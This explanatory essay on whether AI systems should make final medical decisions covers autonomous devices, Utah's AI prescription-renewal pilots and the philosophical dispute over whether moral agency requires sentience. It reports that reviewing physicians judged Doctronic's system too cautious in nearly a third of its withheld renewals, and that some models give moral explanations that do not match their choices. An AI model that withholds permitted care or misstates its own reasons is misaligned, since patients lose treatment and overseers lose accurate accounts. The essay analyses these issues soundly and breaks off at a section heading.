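# Should AI Systems Make the Final Decision on Medical and Biological Interventions in Humans?

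## The question and the argument behind it

Hospitals, clinics and insurers use artificial intelligence (AI) to interpret medical images, estimate risks, draft records and propose treatments. Who may decide what happens to a person's body is a long-standing question in medical ethics, and these systems make software a possible answer. The dispute is about whether an AI system should ever make the final decision about a patient's body, rather than advise a person who makes it.

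In a hypothetical case, a 71-year-old woman with diabetes has a foot infection that has reached the bone. Her surgeons can amputate below the knee now, or they can try to restore the blood supply and give antibiotics for several weeks, at the risk that the infection spreads and kills her. An AI system estimates her risk of dying within a year at 12% with the amputation and 19% without it (both figures are invented).

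In one hospital, the system displays these figures and recommends amputation. A surgeon reads the recommendation, examines the woman's foot and decides on a plan with her. In another hospital, the system produces the same output, then books the operating theatre, cancels the antibiotics and instructs the surgical team. Under that hospital's rules, the general consent form she signed on admission covers any treatment the system selects. A human surgeon still performs the operation, but the system makes the final decision.

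A biological intervention is an act that changes a person's body or how it functions, such as a drug, an operation, an implant or a gene edit, or a decision to withhold or stop one. Both the amputation and the cancelled antibiotics are examples. A final decision is a choice that takes effect on the body without further approval from a person, unless someone steps in. If a nurse can halt the operation by pressing a button, the system's decision is still final, because the operation goes ahead if she does nothing. Assistance is AI output that informs a choice a person then makes, as in the first hospital. The second hospital runs an autonomous clinical AI, a system that makes final decisions in individual cases within limits that people set in advance.

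The US National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 defines AI as a machine-based system that can make "predictions, recommendations or decisions" (quoted in KFF, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Health Policy*, 2026). The same software can supply a recommendation or a decision, depending on what the hospital connects it to.

Edmund Pellegrino, a physician and philosopher of medicine, divided clinical judgement into three questions: what can be wrong with the patient, what can be done, and what should be done. Omeljančiuk, Peičius and colleagues (2026) apply this division to AI in *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight*. Diagnostic tools have long helped with the first question, and AI now helps with the second by setting out the alternatives. They argue that the third requires practical wisdom, which joins medical knowledge to the patient's values and circumstances. In the woman's case,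 the gap of seven percentage points in her risk of death is part of the answer to the second question. The argument against AI authority is about the third, which here is whether seven points are worth a leg to someone who lives alone up two flights of stairs.

### The argument in numbered premises

- (1) Present AI systems have no experience of pain, of consenting or refusing, or of irreversible loss.
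- (2) Whoever has the last word over a person's body must understand what is at stake for that person and must be able to answer for the result.
- (3a) Understanding of this kind requires experience.
- (3b) Answering for harm requires a being that others can blame, sanction or compel to make repair.
- Conclusion: AI systems should not have the last word.

Premise 1 is mainly about sentience, the capacity to have experiences that feel good or bad, such as pleasure and pain. Phenomenal consciousness is broader and includes any first-person experience. A creature that saw colours but felt nothing good or bad would be phenomenally conscious but not sentient. Pain requires sentience, but consent requires much more, since a mouse feels pain but does not give or refuse permission for anything.

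No accepted test detects experience from the outside, so premise 1 relies on inference. A language model can describe an amputation from the patient's side because its training text contains many such descriptions, so a moving description is weak evidence that the model feels anything, though it doesn't prove that the model feels nothing. Omeljančiuk and colleagues hold that AI lacks consciousness and that language models which process ethical knowledge only mimic rational thinking, but they assert this more than they argue for it. The case for autonomous clinical AI depends on results for patients, so it could succeed even if the system feels nothing.

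Premise 2 contains most of the argument's moral content. It requires understanding and the ability to answer for one's actions, and a being that met both requirements would come close to being a moral agent, one that can act for moral reasons and be morally responsible for what it does. According to Omeljančiuk and colleagues, Pellegrino holds that a moral agent must understand moral norms, act consciously and assume responsibility. *When Doctors and AI Interact* (2022) adds self-awareness, arguing that an agent must recognize the capacity to decide as its own before it can take on the responsibility that follows. Sentience alone is not enough for moral agency, since a newborn feels pain but is not morally responsible for anything. Philosophers disagree about whether a moral agent must be sentient, and premise 3a depends on a version of that dispute.

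Premises 3a and 3b support the conclusion separately. If the last word requires understanding, and understanding requires experience, then a system without experience may not have the last word. This argument doesn't depend on blame or compensation. The argument from answerability doesn't depend on 3a, but it needs a premise missing from the list, that people cannot blame present AI systems, sanction them or compel them to make repair. That seems right for now, since the system that selected the amputation has no medical licence for a board to revoke and no assets with which to pay damages.

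Premises 3a and 3b support the conclusion independently. If a critic shows that a person can fully understand a kind of pain she has never felt, 3a fails. But if the system chose the amputation based on faulty data, the woman still cannot hold the system accountable, so 3b still supports the conclusion. Similarly, if a legislature requires every such system to carry its own insurance and lets courts withdraw it from use, someone could argue that AI meets the demand for answerability after all. That argument would not affect the objection from understanding.

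The two routes are not always independent. *Moral zombies* (Véliz, 2021) argues that algorithms cannot be accountable because they lack sentience. If the answerability route rests on this argument, it also depends on premise 1, and evidence that a machine could feel would weaken both routes. A defender can avoid this by basing answerability on licences, courts and insurance instead, but a legislature can change those.

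A critic can also defeat both routes at once by rejecting premise 2. None of the premises concerns accuracy. If patients die less often at the second hospital than at the first, the critic will ask why the woman should accept a higher risk of death so that whoever decides for her understands her situation and can answer for the choice. A defender of premise 2 has to say how valuable understanding and answerability are to patients and how many avoidable deaths would outweigh that value, a limit the numbered argument does not set.

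### Which person should decide instead

The conclusion rules out AI as the final decision-maker but leaves open who should decide instead. The woman could decide, by giving or refusing consent to the operation. Her surgeon could decide, by declining to offer a treatment he thinks hopeless. The hospital or the insurer could decide, by refusing to provide or pay for one of the options. A court could decide if she became too ill to speak for herself and her family disagreed. All of these arrangements are consistent with the conclusion, but they can lead to opposite outcomes for her leg.

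The two versions of the argument favour different people. If experience qualifies someone to decide, the woman has the strongest claim, because she will feel the pain and live with the loss, while a surgeon who has performed 500 amputations may never have had one. The surgeon and the hospital have the better claim if the qualification is answerability, since a medical board can discipline the surgeon and a court can order the hospital to pay, whereas she owes nobody compensation for what she permits on her own body.

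Professional bodies tend to give the final decision to the physician. The American Medical Association's *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts* (2026) describes the association's human-in-the-loop policy as requiring a physician to make the final call. (A human in the loop is a person who must approve each AI output before it takes effect.) The passage concerns insurers' decisions about coverage, where the alternative to a physician is often a company's software. In treatment decisions, the same rule does not settle what happens when the surgeon approves the amputation and the woman refuses it. Omeljančiuk and colleagues also put clinical judgement first among their requirements for using AI, though they see the clinician's task as interpretation, helping patients reach decisions that fit their own values and lives.

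Legislatures have focused on institutions. In 2026, eight US states passed laws that restrict insurers from denying or reducing a patient's coverage based on software alone, according to KFF's *Rules Governing Human Oversight of AI in Health Care*. These laws can affect whether patients get treatment, because someone who cannot afford an operation without insurance may not have it. They bring a person back into the coverage decision, but the insurer still makes it.

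### Three claims that people run together

The main American physicians' organisations say AI should only assist physicians. In June 2026, the American Medical Association (AMA) adopted policies under which AI should be an assistive tool and not an autonomous decision-maker. The American College of Physicians (ACP), which represents specialists in internal medicine, recommended a supportive role for AI in a policy paper (announced in ACP, 2024) and called for preserving physician judgement in an ethics paper (announced in ACP, 2026). Ezekiel Emanuel, a former White House health policy adviser, and three co-authors dispute this position in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an August 2026 essay in the medical journal JAMA.

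Someone who opposes letting AI make the final decision may mean that AI is not yet good enough, that it could never have legitimate authority to decide, or that it should not decide under current institutions. These claims need different evidence, and a person can hold any one of them and reject the others.

The claim that AI is not yet good enough is empirical and may stop being true. A trial could compare deaths, lost limbs and later regret among patients like the woman, with the system deciding in one group and surgeons in the other. If the system did better, the claim would no longer hold for that decision, but the result would not extend to brain surgery or the care of children. The AMA has moved some way towards this kind of test. In October 2026 it released a voluntary framework for agentic AI, which here means AI that performs clinical functions. Kallur's *American Medical Association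 Releases AI Governance Framework* quotes its central principle: "clinical authority should be earned through evidence and maintained through demonstrated performance". Authority and oversight may change with the evidence, and the oversight may be "human or institutional", in Kallur's summary. The framework grants no system any authority, but its principle that evidence can earn authority is in tension with a policy from four months earlier that AI should not be an autonomous decision-maker.

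No trial could refute the claim that AI could never be a legitimate decider. Omeljančiuk and colleagues come close to this position. They argue that AI lacks moral sensitivity, the practical ability to notice what matters morally in a situation, and that larger datasets or more sophisticated designs would not supply it. They accept that AI can be accurate, and write that where evidence shows a tool reduces error in some task, a clinician who declines to use it without justification fails a professional duty. On this view, the surgeon may be obliged to consult the system but must not follow it blindly. But they also describe clinicians as "presently better positioned" to tell what is clinically right from what is statistically probable, and "presently" fits the weaker claim that AI is not yet good enough. The numbered argument doesn't establish that AI could never be a legitimate decider either,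 since premise 1 describes present systems. A defender would have to show that no future machine could have the relevant experience, or that none could be held accountable for harm.

The claim about present institutions depends on law, payment and licensing. According to epocrates, a clinical reference service that summarized the JAMA essay, US health care has no payment category for care without a clinician, and regulation and liability rules are both designed for care supervised by a human. The law firm Holland & Knight, in *The AI Doctor Will See You Now* (2026), finds that US states are willing to let AI support care, and in some cases deliver it, but expect licensed humans to stay accountable. Even if the system outperforms the surgeon, it might be wrong to let it make the final decision in a state that has not settled who compensates a woman whose leg it should have saved. That objection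 disappears once the state settles the matter. Emanuel and his co-authors start from the same gaps but draw the opposite practical lesson, that policymakers urgently need to fill them.

People easily shift between these claims in public statements. "As it is today, physicians have to be in the loop," the AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, said in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026). "As it is today" suits a claim about current systems or institutions. But in the same interview he called the practice of medicine "an art", which sounds like a reason that would still apply however much the software improved. Premise 3b is similarly ambiguous. A legislature could arrange for something close to answering for harm if that means holding a licence and paying damages, but no statute would be enough if it means feeling the force of blame.

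## Decisions about the body that machines already make

Some machines have made final decisions about people's bodies for decades. Surgeons first implanted an automatic defibrillator in a patient in 1980, and these devices deliver shocks without anyone approving each one. Four questions help show how much a machine decides: who set the goal, who made the decision in this case, who could have stopped it in time, and who reviews it afterwards.

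### Defibrillators and insulin pumps

An implanted defibrillator treats heart rhythms that can kill within minutes. A wire in the heart detects each beat's electrical signal, and the device measures the time between beats. If the heart rate stays above a set limit for long enough, the device runs further checks, such as whether the fast rhythm began suddenly and whether the beats are regular, to tell a lethal rhythm from a harmless one. It may first try a burst of rapid pacing. If that fails, it charges, checks the rhythm again and delivers a shock. Most of these devices follow fixed rules and don't learn from data, so they count as AI only in a loose sense.

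The patient and her cardiologist set the goal when they agree to implant a defibrillator, and the cardiologist programs the heart rate at which treatment starts. The device then delivers shocks without human approval. A clinician can suspend shocks from most models by holding a magnet over the device, but rarely in time to prevent an unexpected one, and the patient may already be unconscious. Afterwards, clinic staff review the stored recording and can change the settings.

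An implanted defibrillator can misclassify a harmless fast rhythm, or electrical noise from a broken wire, as a lethal rhythm and shock someone who is awake and does not need it. Medtronic stopped selling its Sprint Fidelis wires in 2007 because they were prone to fracture, and patients who already had one had to choose between keeping a suspect wire and having surgery to replace it. Cardiologists do not choose each shock, but they set the limits the device follows, and those limits can affect survival. In MADIT-RIT, a randomized trial that Arthur Moss and colleagues published in 2012, cardiologists programmed some devices to treat only faster rhythms. Patients with those devices received fewer unnecessary treatments and died less often than patients with conventional settings.

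A closed-loop insulin pump makes smaller decisions far more often. A sensor under the patient's skin measures glucose about every five minutes and sends the reading to the pump. Software predicts her glucose level, raises or lowers the flow of insulin, and adjusts it again after the next reading. Most systems still need her to enter her meals, because injected insulin acts too slowly for the software to correct the rise in glucose after a large meal. She and her clinician set how much insulin she needs for a given amount of carbohydrate, and in many systems she can raise the glucose target before exercise. She can stop the pump or take over the dosing, but not if she sleeps through its alarm. She and her clinician can review the pump's record later.

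Nobody can remove insulin once the pump has delivered it, though the patient can eat sugar to counter an excess. If the sensor reads too high, the pump gives insulin the patient doesn't need, and if the tube blocks, the patient gets none while the software counts the dose as delivered. In 2024, Tandem Diabetes Care recalled a version of its iPhone app because a fault outside the dosing software drained the pump's battery, so pumps could shut down earlier than users expected.

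### Retinal screening and surgical robots

In 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized IDx-DR, the first system to screen for diabetic eye disease without a clinician reading the images. Staff at a primary care clinic photograph the patient's retinas, and the software produces either a referral to an eye specialist or an instruction to screen again in a year. The software makes the diagnosis using a referral threshold that the manufacturer and the FDA set.

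A specialist examines everyone the software refers, so no intervention follows from that diagnosis alone. A negative result is closer to a final decision, because the patient goes home and nobody checks it. In the trial behind the authorization, which Michael Abràmoff and colleagues published in 2018, the software detected about 87% of patients whose disease was serious enough to refer. The others would have been told they could wait, although some might have gone to a specialist anyway if their sight had changed.

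Most surgical robots in hospitals reproduce the movements of a surgeon's hands and decide nothing. In 2025, however, a team led from Johns Hopkins University reported that its research robot, SRT-H, had clipped and cut the duct and artery of eight pig gallbladders outside the body, correcting its own errors as it went. The robot, trained on recordings of surgeons at work, chose where to grip, clip and cut during an operation the researchers had selected. A badly placed cut could severely injure a patient, but this test involved no patients.

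### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah is testing whether software can renew prescriptions. In 2024, its legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can agree with other state regulators to suspend a rule for one company while the state collects evidence. Doctronic, a telehealth company, obtained such an agreement for prescription renewals. State and federal laws do not otherwise let AI programs handle prescriptions, according to the Associated Press article *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), though the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene.

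Reports of the start date differ because they refer to different events. All the parties signed the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), despite the word "Draft" in its title, and its 12-month term began with the last signature, on 24 October 2025. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* dates the programme's start to December, citing a Politico story. The Utah Department of Commerce announced the programme on 6 January 2026 in *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*.

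A patient opens an account, proves her identity and photographs the label of her current medicine. The software matches the label to her name and searches Surescripts, a network that holds pharmacy records, for a more recent prescription. It then asks what the medicine is for, whether it works, what side effects she has noticed, what else she takes and whether her health has changed. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, it renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It is not allowed to start a medicine or change a dose. Complicated or conflicting cases go to a physician, and the patient or the pharmacist can ask for a physician at any point.

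The signed agreement lists 192 drugs and drug combinations, including statins, antidepressants and contraceptives. Early press coverage gave the figure as 190, which looks like rounding. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the state has since removed flecainide, which treats irregular heart rhythms, and butalbital, a sedative used in some headache tablets. That leaves 190 if nothing else has changed.

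The state excluded controlled substances, injectable drugs, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that require routine laboratory monitoring, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026). Becker's also mentions pain management drugs, but that exclusion must be narrower than it sounds, because the signed list includes ibuprofen, naproxen and ketorolac. The laboratory exclusion is not strict either. The list includes levothyroxine, although physicians normally monitor patients on it with thyroid tests. The memorandum also proposes requiring laboratory results for the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban and the diuretic chlorthalidone, all of which the office had already approved for renewal by the system.

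Laboratory results matter here because the system can work without the patient's medical record. Surescripts can show that a patient collected her tablets, but not that her kidneys have deteriorated since. The office accepted that missing information matters most in chronic disease, which the pilot covers, but recommended only that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or have a free telehealth appointment. A strict requirement could shut out people without a regular doctor, and the office cited an estimate that 22.1% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. It also noted that Utah pharmacists can already give emergency refills from pharmacy records without the prescriber's authorization, but conceded that pharmacists talk to patients face to face.

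### How much physicians review

In the pilot's first phase, a physician approves every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy, so Becker's description of the system as renewing prescriptions "without physician involvement" was not true of that phase. The signed agreement set this phase at 250 patients. For the next 1,000 patients, physicians were to review every renewal after the system had sent it, and from then on 5–10% of renewals each month. The state has since changed the first threshold. Each group of drugs must now reach 250 filled prescriptions separately, and the office must approve the move to the second phase.

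The pilot was still in its first phase in August 2026, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The article describes the second phase as a review of 10% of cases, but the signed agreement requires a review of every case in that phase. The initial term ends in October 2026, and the state would have to extend it for the pilot to continue.

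Every prescription carries a licensed physician's name, including those the system would send by itself. The physician can authorize these through a protocol set for the software, without reviewing the individual case. Under the agreement, the state also will not take certain disciplinary action against clinicians who are involved in a renewal only as the named prescriber. In the later phases, the software would therefore make the decision in each case, even though the prescription would carry a physician's name.

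### What the renewal figures show

Doctronic supported its application with a comparison of its system and board-certified clinicians in 500 urgent-care telehealth visits. The company counted the treatment plans as aligned in 496 visits (99.2%), but the leading diagnoses matched in only 81%. In about 90 visits, therefore, the plans counted as aligned even though the leading diagnoses differed. Different illnesses can call for the same treatment, but the gap suggests that the standard for alignment was fairly easy to meet.

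The system can also agree with a clinician and be wrong, because both can make the same mistake. The company's summary includes no patient outcomes. Urgent care mostly concerns new complaints, while a renewal depends on whether a medicine that suited the patient last year still does. The two men who run the company co-wrote the study. One of them, the physician Adam Oskowitz, told Politico that the system is "infinitely safer than a human doctor", but nothing in the 500 visits supports that claim.

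The pilot's results are more relevant, although they come from Doctronic's physicians and a small sample. Fierce Healthcare reports that over the first five months the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, and a second physician looked at the request. At least one of the two accepted 97% of the recommended renewals. At these rates, the system would recommend 720 renewals for every 1,000 requests. The first physician would question about 65 of them, and neither physician would accept about 22. In the second phase, the prescriptions would already have gone to the pharmacy by the time a physician questioned them.

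The system did not approve the other 28% of cases, and physicians thought it had been too cautious in 31% of these. Oskowitz said the company could "tune the system" to approve more. Patients would then face fewer needless delays, but the agreement rates collected so far would apply to an earlier version of the system. The American College of Physicians objected more broadly, in a letter to the chair of the state's medical board, that agreement rates alone do not establish that the tool is safe for independent use across real-world patients.

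About three months after the launch, neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic rated the risk from its disagreements with physicians as minor to moderate at most. Outside testers who attacked the system found potential weaknesses, but the office judged that the safeguards make harm to typical users much less likely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefit. Physicians approved every renewal during this period, so the record cannot show how safe the system would be without them.

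In April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The board had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. It argued that each refill needs a fresh clinical assessment because patients who keep refilling without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) stated that a licensed physician was reviewing every decision. That review addresses the board's concern during the first phase, but the pilot is designed to move beyond that phase. The office and the board have since formed a joint working group.

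### First prescriptions for acne

Utah's newer pilot lets software start a treatment. Nolla Health's app uses photographs of an adult's face and structured clinical data to select from preapproved acne creams and gels, such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. The state excludes oral drugs, severe acne, and patients who are pregnant or breastfeeding. Nolla says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in real-world cases, a figure with the same limits as Doctronic's.

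Sources disagree on how physicians review the system's prescriptions. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), one physician approves each prescription for the first 100 patients. The system then prescribes by itself for 500 patients, while a physician reviews the cases daily. After that, physicians review a weekly sample. According to the state, two independent physicians must approve each prescription in the first stage. The company can apply to move to the next stage once physicians and the system agree in at least 95% of cases and the system has missed none of its mandatory stops "across hundreds of cases". Review after the fact is then weekly, and later monthly, covering at least 10% of prescriptions.

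The state's account should carry more weight on what the regulator requires, but it describes a general model for such pilots. Only Nolla's signed agreement could settle the exact terms. In both accounts, physicians initially approve prescriptions before they are issued, and review them afterwards only in later stages. The pilot runs until 5 October 2027.

Utah has also authorized Legion Health and August AI to renew prescriptions, and Expect Fitness to plan pelvic floor exercises. ASCO AI in Oncology reported on 8 October 2026 that the August AI and Expect Fitness pilots had not begun.

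### Which of these decisions are final

The defibrillator and the insulin pump make final decisions about the body, since nobody has to approve the shock or the dose. The retinal software makes a final diagnosis, and the surgical robots have not yet decided anything about a patient. Doctronic's system was still only assisting in August 2026, because a physician approved each renewal, and the same is true of the first stage of the acne pilot. In their later phases, both systems would make the final prescribing decision. A pharmacist would still have to dispense the medicine and the patient would have to take it, so either could stop a bad prescription.

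The defibrillator and the pump each serve a narrow goal that the patient accepted beforehand, such as restoring her heart rhythm or keeping her glucose within a range. The machine decides when to act and how much to deliver. The woman with the infected foot has not settled her goal, because she still has to decide how much risk she would take to keep her leg. Renewing a prescription is closer to the pump's case, since a clinician has already chosen the medicine and the patient is asking to continue it. A first prescription for acne gives the software more to decide, but it can choose only among treatments that people have approved in advance.

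The machines differ more in how quickly anyone can correct them. The pump gets a new reading within minutes. A defibrillator cannot undo a shock, but waiting for a person could kill the patient, which is a strong reason to let it act alone. Quick correction and urgency do not do much to justify Doctronic's autonomy, because a 90-day supply of tablets rarely requires a decision within seconds, and the system may receive no new information about the patient's body until she asks for the next supply. The case for letting it act alone depends on how safe the listed drugs are to continue without an examination, and on how many patients would otherwise go without them.

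## Whether a decision-maker must be able to feel pain

Few patients would refuse an insulin pump just because it feels nothing, since it doesn't need to understand why low blood sugar is bad for them. But whoever makes the final decision about the leg of the woman with the infected foot has to weigh a higher risk of death against pain, disability and loss. According to premise 3a, only a being with experience can understand what those are. Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, defends a version of this premise, and Jen Semler, who wrote her doctorate there, rejects it.

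### Véliz's moral zombies

In the philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary creature that matches a human molecule for molecule and behaves just like one, but has no conscious experience. It cries at sad films without feeling sad. Philosophers use zombies to argue against physicalism, the theory that the universe is entirely physical. They reason that if such a creature could exist, consciousness must be something more than the body.

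Véliz applies the thought experiment to morality. Her moral zombies may donate to charity and protect the vulnerable, or insult and betray people, but they never feel pain, empathy, remorse or guilt. They could do good and harm, as a hurricane can, but she argues that they could not be moral agents. In her view, algorithms are similar because they make decisions that help and hurt people but feel nothing.

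Véliz starts from the premise that moral agents act for reasons they care about because they understand why those reasons matter. Suppose a robot offers to carry a woman's heavy shopping. Véliz argues that the woman's aching arms are not the robot's reason for helping, because it doesn't want to relieve them and doesn't know what an ache feels like. The robot is only following an instruction triggered by the sight of someone struggling.

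Caring, in turn, requires sentience. A person who is about to hurt someone imagines the result, remembers what pain is like and may flinch. Véliz describes sentience as the basis of an internal "moral lab" in which people try out actions before taking them. A system that feels nothing can assign a number to each value on a list, but none of those values matters to it.

She supports this step with a claim from the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume that belief alone does not move anyone to act morally. On Hume's account, a surgeon who believes an operation will leave his patient in pain will not act differently unless he also has some feeling about her pain. A being without feelings could therefore hold every true belief about suffering and still have no moral motive. It could not act for moral reasons, so it could not be a moral agent.

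Véliz concedes that a person need not have felt a particular pain to respond to it properly. Someone who has never given birth can still feel for a woman in labour and want to help her. Similar experience narrows what Véliz calls the empathy gap, but a general sense of what pleasure and pain are like is enough.

She also considers the objection that a system which behaved exactly like a moral agent would be one. One of her replies is that programmers can only give a machine stand-ins for moral reasons. For example, a programmer who wants a system to avoid causing suffering might instruct it never to make anyone cry, but a nurse is right to vaccinate a child even though it makes the child cry. The programmer can add an exception for vaccines, but the system will still go wrong in the next case nobody foresaw, such as a physiotherapist who makes a patient cry by having them walk the day after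 surgery.

The vaccination example is a good argument against crude rules, but it gives little support to the claim about sentience. A nurse who felt pain would also fail the child by following the same crude rule, while a machine that felt nothing might not if it judged cases flexibly. Véliz's case therefore depends mainly on the links between feeling and caring, and between caring and acting for reasons.

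### Language models that respond to reasons

Writing in 2021 about software that selects job applicants, plays chess or drives cars, Véliz argued that people can program an algorithm but cannot persuade it with good reasons. Taken literally, that is no longer true. If someone tells a language model that a patient lives alone up two flights of stairs and fears a nursing home more than death, its recommendation may change, even though no programmer wrote a rule for those circumstances. Current models can also explain why it is right to vaccinate a crying child. Véliz's claim that algorithms cannot question the task they are given also looks weaker, since chatbots often refuse requests, though their developers train them to do so.

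A defender of Véliz can reply that the models respond to words, not reasons. The evidence on this is mixed. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) re-examines a test that scored models' answers to moral dilemmas against philosophers' checklists of the points a good analysis of each dilemma should cover. Leading models earned about 70% of the available marks. Zhu and Lazar then had models write the checklists themselves. On 100 dilemmas, checklists by three leading models covered 84–89% of the philosophers' points, and the models also raised many relevant points that the philosophers had left out.

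This result is less impressive than it first looks, because a model can cover most of the philosophers' points by listing nearly everything that might be relevant. LLaMA 3.1 8B, a small model, covered 86% of them, more than the much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, but its direct answers earned only 54%. Zhu and Lazar accept that writing a checklist demonstrates knowledge, and that organizing the points into a reasoned answer is a different ability. The woman's surgeon has to list what is at stake and also decide how much each thing matters in her case.

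Irrelevant details can also affect models' moral judgements. Oh and Demberg (2025) found in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that models' answers were highly sensitive to changes as slight as relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)". MINT Research's *Language Model Moral Competence* describes experiments by Kilov and colleagues in which models generally outperformed non-expert humans on standard moral dilemmas. But several models did significantly worse than humans on new scenarios that buried the morally important facts among irrelevant details, and clinical records are more like these scenarios. Those experiments tested models that are now old, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and newer ones may do better.

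The reasons a model gives may also have little to do with its choice. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, a March 2026 study, graded the explanations of 13 language models by stage of moral development. It reports that all 13 mostly gave explanations at the two highest stages, which appeal to ideas such as human dignity and universal rights. Some models gave these explanations for choices that belonged to a much lower stage.

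A language model calculates how probable each possible next word is and then selects one, usually with some randomness. The same model could therefore recommend amputation on one run and antibiotics on the next without having changed its mind. Keshet (2026) argues in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* that this variation is not choice, and that the model never holds its answer as a commitment of its own. Better test scores would not answer this objection.

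Relabelling effects and mismatched explanations are faults of reliability that developers may be able to correct, but correcting them would not give the model feelings. Only Véliz's claim that nothing matters to language models still applies fully to them. Tests of moral reasoning do not measure whether anything matters to a model, and they may not even measure what a hospital would need to know before relying on one. The philosopher Joshua May and researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere argue in *Nature* that current tests do not prove moral competence. May's university, the University of Alabama at Birmingham, gives the allocation of organ transplants as an example of a decision for which such proof would be critical.

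### Semler's case for agency without consciousness

Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, asks readers to imagine building a robot that can have any ability except phenomenal consciousness. She argues that the robot could still be a moral agent, because moral agency requires intentional action, moral concepts, responsiveness to moral reasons and moral understanding, and none of these depends on feeling. The robot would still need access consciousness, which means that information is available to it for memory and reasoning.

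Pain is the hardest concept for Semler's view. Someone with a headache has a first-person concept of pain because he knows how it feels. When he thinks about another person's headache, he uses a third-person concept. He knows that it is bad, that the other person wants it to stop and that it will affect what they do. Semler argues that this third-person concept is enough for him to work out what he owes them. A robot could have the third-person concept without the first-person one.

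Semler compares this with the philosopher Frank Jackson's thought experiment about Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. Philosophers disagree about whether Mary learns anything new when she first sees red, but Semler points out that both sides assume she already had the concept of red. In the same way, a being that has never felt pain could have the concept of pain.

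The comparison supports Semler's claim about concepts, but a defender of Véliz can use it too. If Mary learns something when she leaves the room, she learns what red looks like, which has little moral importance. But how pain feels is a large part of why it is bad, so a being that knew everything about pain except how it feels might lack the most morally important knowledge about it.

Semler divides responsiveness to moral reasons into three parts. The agent must notice the morally relevant facts, treat them as counting for or against an action, and change its decision when the facts change. In the woman's case, a system would have to notice that she lives up two flights of stairs and treat the stairs as a reason against amputation. It would also have to give that reason less weight if she moved to a ground-floor flat. People often use feelings to help them do all this, but Semler argues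 that an agent can get the information in other ways. For example, a person can learn that someone else is in pain by being told.

For moral understanding, she borrows six abilities from the philosopher Alison Hills. Take the judgement that the surgeons should not amputate without asking the woman, and the explanation that it is her leg and she is able to decide. Someone who understands why the judgement is true can:

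- follow the explanation when another person gives it;
- give the explanation in her own words;
- reach the judgement when she is told only the facts in the explanation;
- reach the corresponding judgement in a similar case, such as a man who might lose part of his jaw to cancer;
- supply the explanation when she is told only the judgement;
- supply the corresponding explanation for the man with cancer.

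These are abilities to reason and apply concepts in new situations, and Semler sees nothing in them that requires feeling. A defender of Véliz can object to the word "explain". Suppose the judgement is that surgeons should not operate without an anaesthetic, and the explanation is that it would hurt. A robot could produce that sentence and apply it correctly to new patients. The six abilities do not settle the original dispute, which is whether the robot would grasp the explanation or only know that other people accept it.

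Semler's main objection builds on Véliz's concession that a man can understand labour pain without having felt it. She argues that his understanding must then come from something other than feeling that pain, and she doubts that it comes from extrapolating from his own milder pains. Having been sad does not entitle a person to claim to understand depression, and a depressed friend could fairly resent the claim. People also understand why it is wrong to hurt an octopus, although they cannot imagine being one. Semler therefore thinks her opponents have to explain why knowing that pain is bad is not enough, and why a little experience of pain should enable someone to understand the rest of morality.

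A defender can answer the first objection by saying that someone who knows pain is bad only because everyone avoids it doesn't know why it is bad. Semler replies, drawing on the philosopher Lidal Dror, that exactly how the pain felt matters less than the fact that a person was hurt, and perhaps how much. This seems right when a clinician is choosing a dose of morphine. It is harder to accept when someone has to weigh months of pain against a greater chance of survival, because that choice depends on how bad the pain would be. But the woman could tell a system how much risk she would take to avoid the pain, and the system could use her answer without being able to feel pain itself.

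On motivation, Semler argues that people sometimes do the right thing regardless of how they expect to feel, and that a robot could want others to be well off. Her first point is not an objection to Hume, who never claimed that people act only for their own pleasure. Her second point is stronger, because Hume's argument shows at most that an agent needs a desire as well as a belief, and many philosophers now define desire by its role in producing action rather than by any feeling. If they are right, a robot could have moral motives. Véliz must also show that an unfelt desire is not a form of caring, and Hume's argument doesn't establish that.

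Another reply to Véliz is that people blame companies and hospitals for what they do, though these organizations themselves feel nothing. If a hospital can be a moral agent, moral agency does not require sentience. Semler avoids relying on this argument because an opponent can say that an organization's moral agency comes from its conscious members, and an AI system has no such members.

Semler does not claim that any existing AI system is a moral agent. She says that simple chatbots do not qualify, and that her own claim is speculative to the extent that no existing entity has moral understanding without consciousness. She also accepts that people who base moral responsibility on emotion will not be persuaded. She does not conclude that a robot of the kind she imagines should make every sort of decision, and her later paper, *Moral Agents Unlike Us*, argues that some decisions should stay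 with human agents. Her work therefore offers little support for letting today's software choose between amputation and antibiotics.

### Clinicians who lack pain or empathy

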